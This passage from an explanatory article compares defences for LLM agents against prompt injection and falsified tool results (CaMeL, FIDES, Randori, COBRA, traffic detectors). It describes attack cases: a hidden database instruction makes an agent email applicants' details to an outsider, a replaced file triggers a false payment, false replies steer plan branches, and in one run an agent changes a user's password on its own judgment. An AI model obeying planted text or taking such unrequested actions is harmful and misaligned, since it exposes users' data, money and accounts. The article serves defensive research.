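Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data. Using GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent and none against one with FIDES and its policies. But when there was no attack, FIDES reduced the share of banking tasks completed from 98.8% to 52.5%, and the share of office tasks from 75.0% to 59.0%. The drops were smaller with OpenAI's o1, a stronger model.

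CaMeL shows a similar trade-off. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran it on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2. With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but it completed only 37.5% of tasks, compared with 66.7% with them off. Many tasks became impossible because they require the agent to act on something it has read.

The most recent tests are more encouraging about capable models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested systems in which one agent delegates work to others. On an industrial benchmark, CaMeL without policies lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

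CaMeL can fail when one agent passes text from a database to another. The second agent may treat the text as an instruction from its user, even if both agents run CaMeL. In one demonstration, an instruction hidden in a database of job applicants made the receiving agent email their details to an outsider. An extended version of CaMeL sends instructions and data through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases with no defence, 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL and 0.0% with the extension. The 12.9% is an average across models whose results varied widely, and GPT-5.5 resisted all these attacks with no defence.

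All of this depends on the agent being able to plan its task in advance. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) counted only six AgentDojo tasks that require a change of plan. They wrote 60 tasks that all do, for example because a website asks for a code that it has sent by email. CaMeL completed none of them with any of four models, while GPT-4o with no defence completed 53.3%. Defences that allow some replanning did better. DRIFT completed 30.0% with GPT-4o and let 0.8% of attacks through. The models in this comparison are old, but even a stronger model can't plan in advance for a step that is only revealed during the task.

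The examplelib task is easy to plan, so CaMeL could handle it. Finding out why a program crashes is much more like Li and colleagues' tasks.

### False values in a protected plan

CaMeL's plan for examplelib would query the advisory service and install the version it returns. If the service returns "2.2.0", the plan stays exactly as the privileged model wrote it, but the software installs the wrong release. A policy that requires a trusted version number would prevent this, but it would also block the correct "2.3.1", since both values come from the same service. If the developer marks the service as trusted, both pass, because the label depends on the source and not on whether the value is correct.

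Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori on a system whose security guarantees they verified with a computer-checked proof. Attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. Both were on the same task, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, and the attacker has replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. A Randori plan can declare in advance that certain data is trusted, and in both runs the plans had marked the file as trusted. Without that declaration, the software blocked the false payment, but it would have blocked a genuine bill too. The researchers note that four independent systems fail on much the same few cases, which they regard as the "semantic limit" of information-flow defences.

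A false value can also change which of the plan's existing actions the agent takes. Suppose the plan is to upgrade examplelib if the service reports a flaw, and otherwise to tell the developer that there is no problem. A false reply of "no known flaw" causes the agent to reassure the developer instead of upgrading. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering and describes it as a critical vulnerability that remains after the plan is protected.

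FIDES can let the planning model see a yes-or-no answer extracted from untrusted data, because a single bit is too small to carry a hidden instruction. But the answer can still be false, such as a report that a flaw doesn't exist when it does.

The FIDES tests were also lenient in labeling data as trusted. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted only if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it, so other fields, such as the amount of a bank transaction, counted as trusted. In one run, the agent judged a transaction suspicious because the amount was high, so it changed the user's password. The policy allowed this, and would have allowed it even if somebody had falsified the amount.

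*System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024), an early proposal for integrity labels in language-model systems, argued that integrity has to cover both whether a text is correct and what it might make the system do. Later systems have mostly enforced the second requirement.

### What the defences leave out

Some researchers explicitly exclude false results from the attacks they defend against. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira et al., March 2026) describes a system that learns from an agent's past runs which actions are normal and where their inputs usually come from. *Agent-Sentry* reports that the system blocks 94.3% of successful injections and allows 95.1% of harmless runs. Sequeira and colleagues assume that everything an agent retrieves arrives without tampering, and they exclude man-in-the-middle attacks and DNS spoofing, so the system was not built to stop a hostile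 router or resolver.

Sequeira and colleagues also exclude attacks that change the agent's answer but cause no action, such as one that makes it summarise an email wrongly. *AttriGuard* (2026), which describes another defence against prompt injection, excludes them too. That is reasonable for a system that works by intercepting tool calls, but it leaves out attacks that give a developer a false "yes" when they ask whether examplelib is safe.

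*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) covers attackers who manipulate the content of web services without adding any instructions. Its system, COBRA, can check each web request against the addresses and fields that the current branch of the plan permits. This limits where a deceived agent can send requests, but a false reply that stays within those limits would still get through.

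| Defence | False data with no instructions in it | Tampering on the network |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry | Excluded if it changes only the answer | Excluded |
| AttriGuard | Excluded if it changes only the answer | Not a stated target |
| CaMeL | Excluded when the user tells the agent to follow a document | Not a stated target |
| FIDES | Limits the actions it can cause, but not wrong content | Covered only for sources labelled untrusted |
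| COBRA | Included when it selects a branch or sets a parameter | Not a stated target |

With FIDES, a reply from a trusted source keeps its trusted label even if a router alters it. Before software marks a tool result as trusted, it should check a signature or at least know that no relay could have changed the result.

### Detectors that watch tool traffic

Another approach is to look for signs of tampering in the traffic between an agent and its tools. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) includes falsified responses among the attacks to detect, such as when a compromised tool server changes the result of a safety check from true to false. Its main dataset contains 605 normal sessions and 3,797 attacked ones.

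Zavrak found that detectors identified attacked sessions far better from the content of tool calls and replies than from metadata, such as tool names and the length of replies. Zavrak scored each detector by how often it ranked an attacked session as more suspicious than a normal one, so guessing would score 0.5. A detector that used only metadata scored 0.64. The same type of detector scored 0.917 when it used content, and a simpler statistical method scored 0.975.

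In one test, the detector caught 82% of the 77 sessions in which only tool outputs had changed. This is one of the few direct measurements of how well falsified results can be detected, but it may not hold against a careful attacker. All the attacked sessions came from a single language model, while the normal ones came from eight, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise that model's style. It also caught only 37% of cases in which a single value in a tool's input, such as a file path, had changed, and a changed version number in a reply is a similarly small edit.

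False alarms are a bigger obstacle. The detectors flagged between 7% and 19% of normal sessions in the main dataset. Suppose one session in 1,000 is under attack and a company uses the detector with the fewest false alarms, which catches 93% of attacks. In 10,000 sessions, it would find about nine of the ten attacks and raise about 700 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 80 would be real.

The detectors also can't classify a session until it is complete. They can help a company decide which sessions to investigate, but by then the agent has installed the package or made the payment.

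### What a person can see that the agent cannot

Many systems ask a person to decide whether to allow doubtful actions. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent prompts lead to confirmation fatigue, in which people approve requests without reading them. They also warn that attackers can deceive the person directly, though they don't measure either effect.

Approval adds little if the person sees only the false reply that the agent saw. A person does have some advantages, though they mostly lie outside the approval screen:

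- **Another route to the facts.** The reviewer can telephone a supplier to confirm a bank account, or read the project's release notes on a phone that doesn't use the office network. A browser on the same network shares the resolver with the agent, but at least it doesn't send its pages through the agent's model router.
- **Knowledge that nobody wrote down.** An accountant may remember that a supplier has used the same bank for ten years.
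- **The purpose of the task.** The developer knows that the point of the upgrade was to move to a newer release, so 2.2.0 looks wrong at once.

The reviewer's advantage is information from a channel the attacker doesn't control, and a hurried reviewer who never uses such a channel loses that advantage. A capable agent could gain some of it too if the developer gave the agent a second route to the information or more background.

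An approval screen can help people check a result by showing where it came from. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), labels record which sources influenced a value, so anything derived from a page on phony.com is labeled with that domain. Software could use such labels to show that a version number came from one advisory service and that no other source has confirmed it. The software should generate this part of the screen itself, because a description written by the model may repeat a false result. It could also ask for approval only when an important action is determined by a single unconfirmed source, so that people would have fewer requests to review and more time for each.

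### Delayed and reversible actions

A company can also let the agent act on unverified data only when the action is reversible. A coding agent can make the examplelib change on a separate branch, where it affects nobody until a developer merges it. A payment agent can schedule a transfer for the next day instead of sending it at once.

There seem to be no published measurements of how much this reduces the harm from false results, but it is possible to estimate when a delay is worth its cost. Suppose an agent is about to pay $10,000 to an account that three services have confirmed, with the 0.12% error rate from the earlier example. If a one-day delay would expose half of the errors, it saves an average of

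0.0012 × 0.5 × $10,000 = $6

For a $1 million payment, the figure is $600. A company could reasonably hold the large payment and send the small one. The estimate covers only accidents, so the possibility of a deliberate attack is a reason to hold more payments than the estimate alone would justify.

A delay helps only if somebody has the information and the motive to object in time. A blockchain oracle with a dispute round pays people to look for errors. A waiting period for new packages works because security companies scan popular releases within hours. No outsiders are checking a false result sent to a single agent, so the company has to arrange its own check, for instance by having the software query the advisory service again the next day from a different network.

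Some actions only look reversible. Uninstalling a malicious package doesn't recover the passwords it has already sent out, and deleting an email from the sender's folder doesn't remove it from the recipient's. A developer who is relying on being able to undo an installation should therefore run it first in an isolated environment without real credentials or open internet access.
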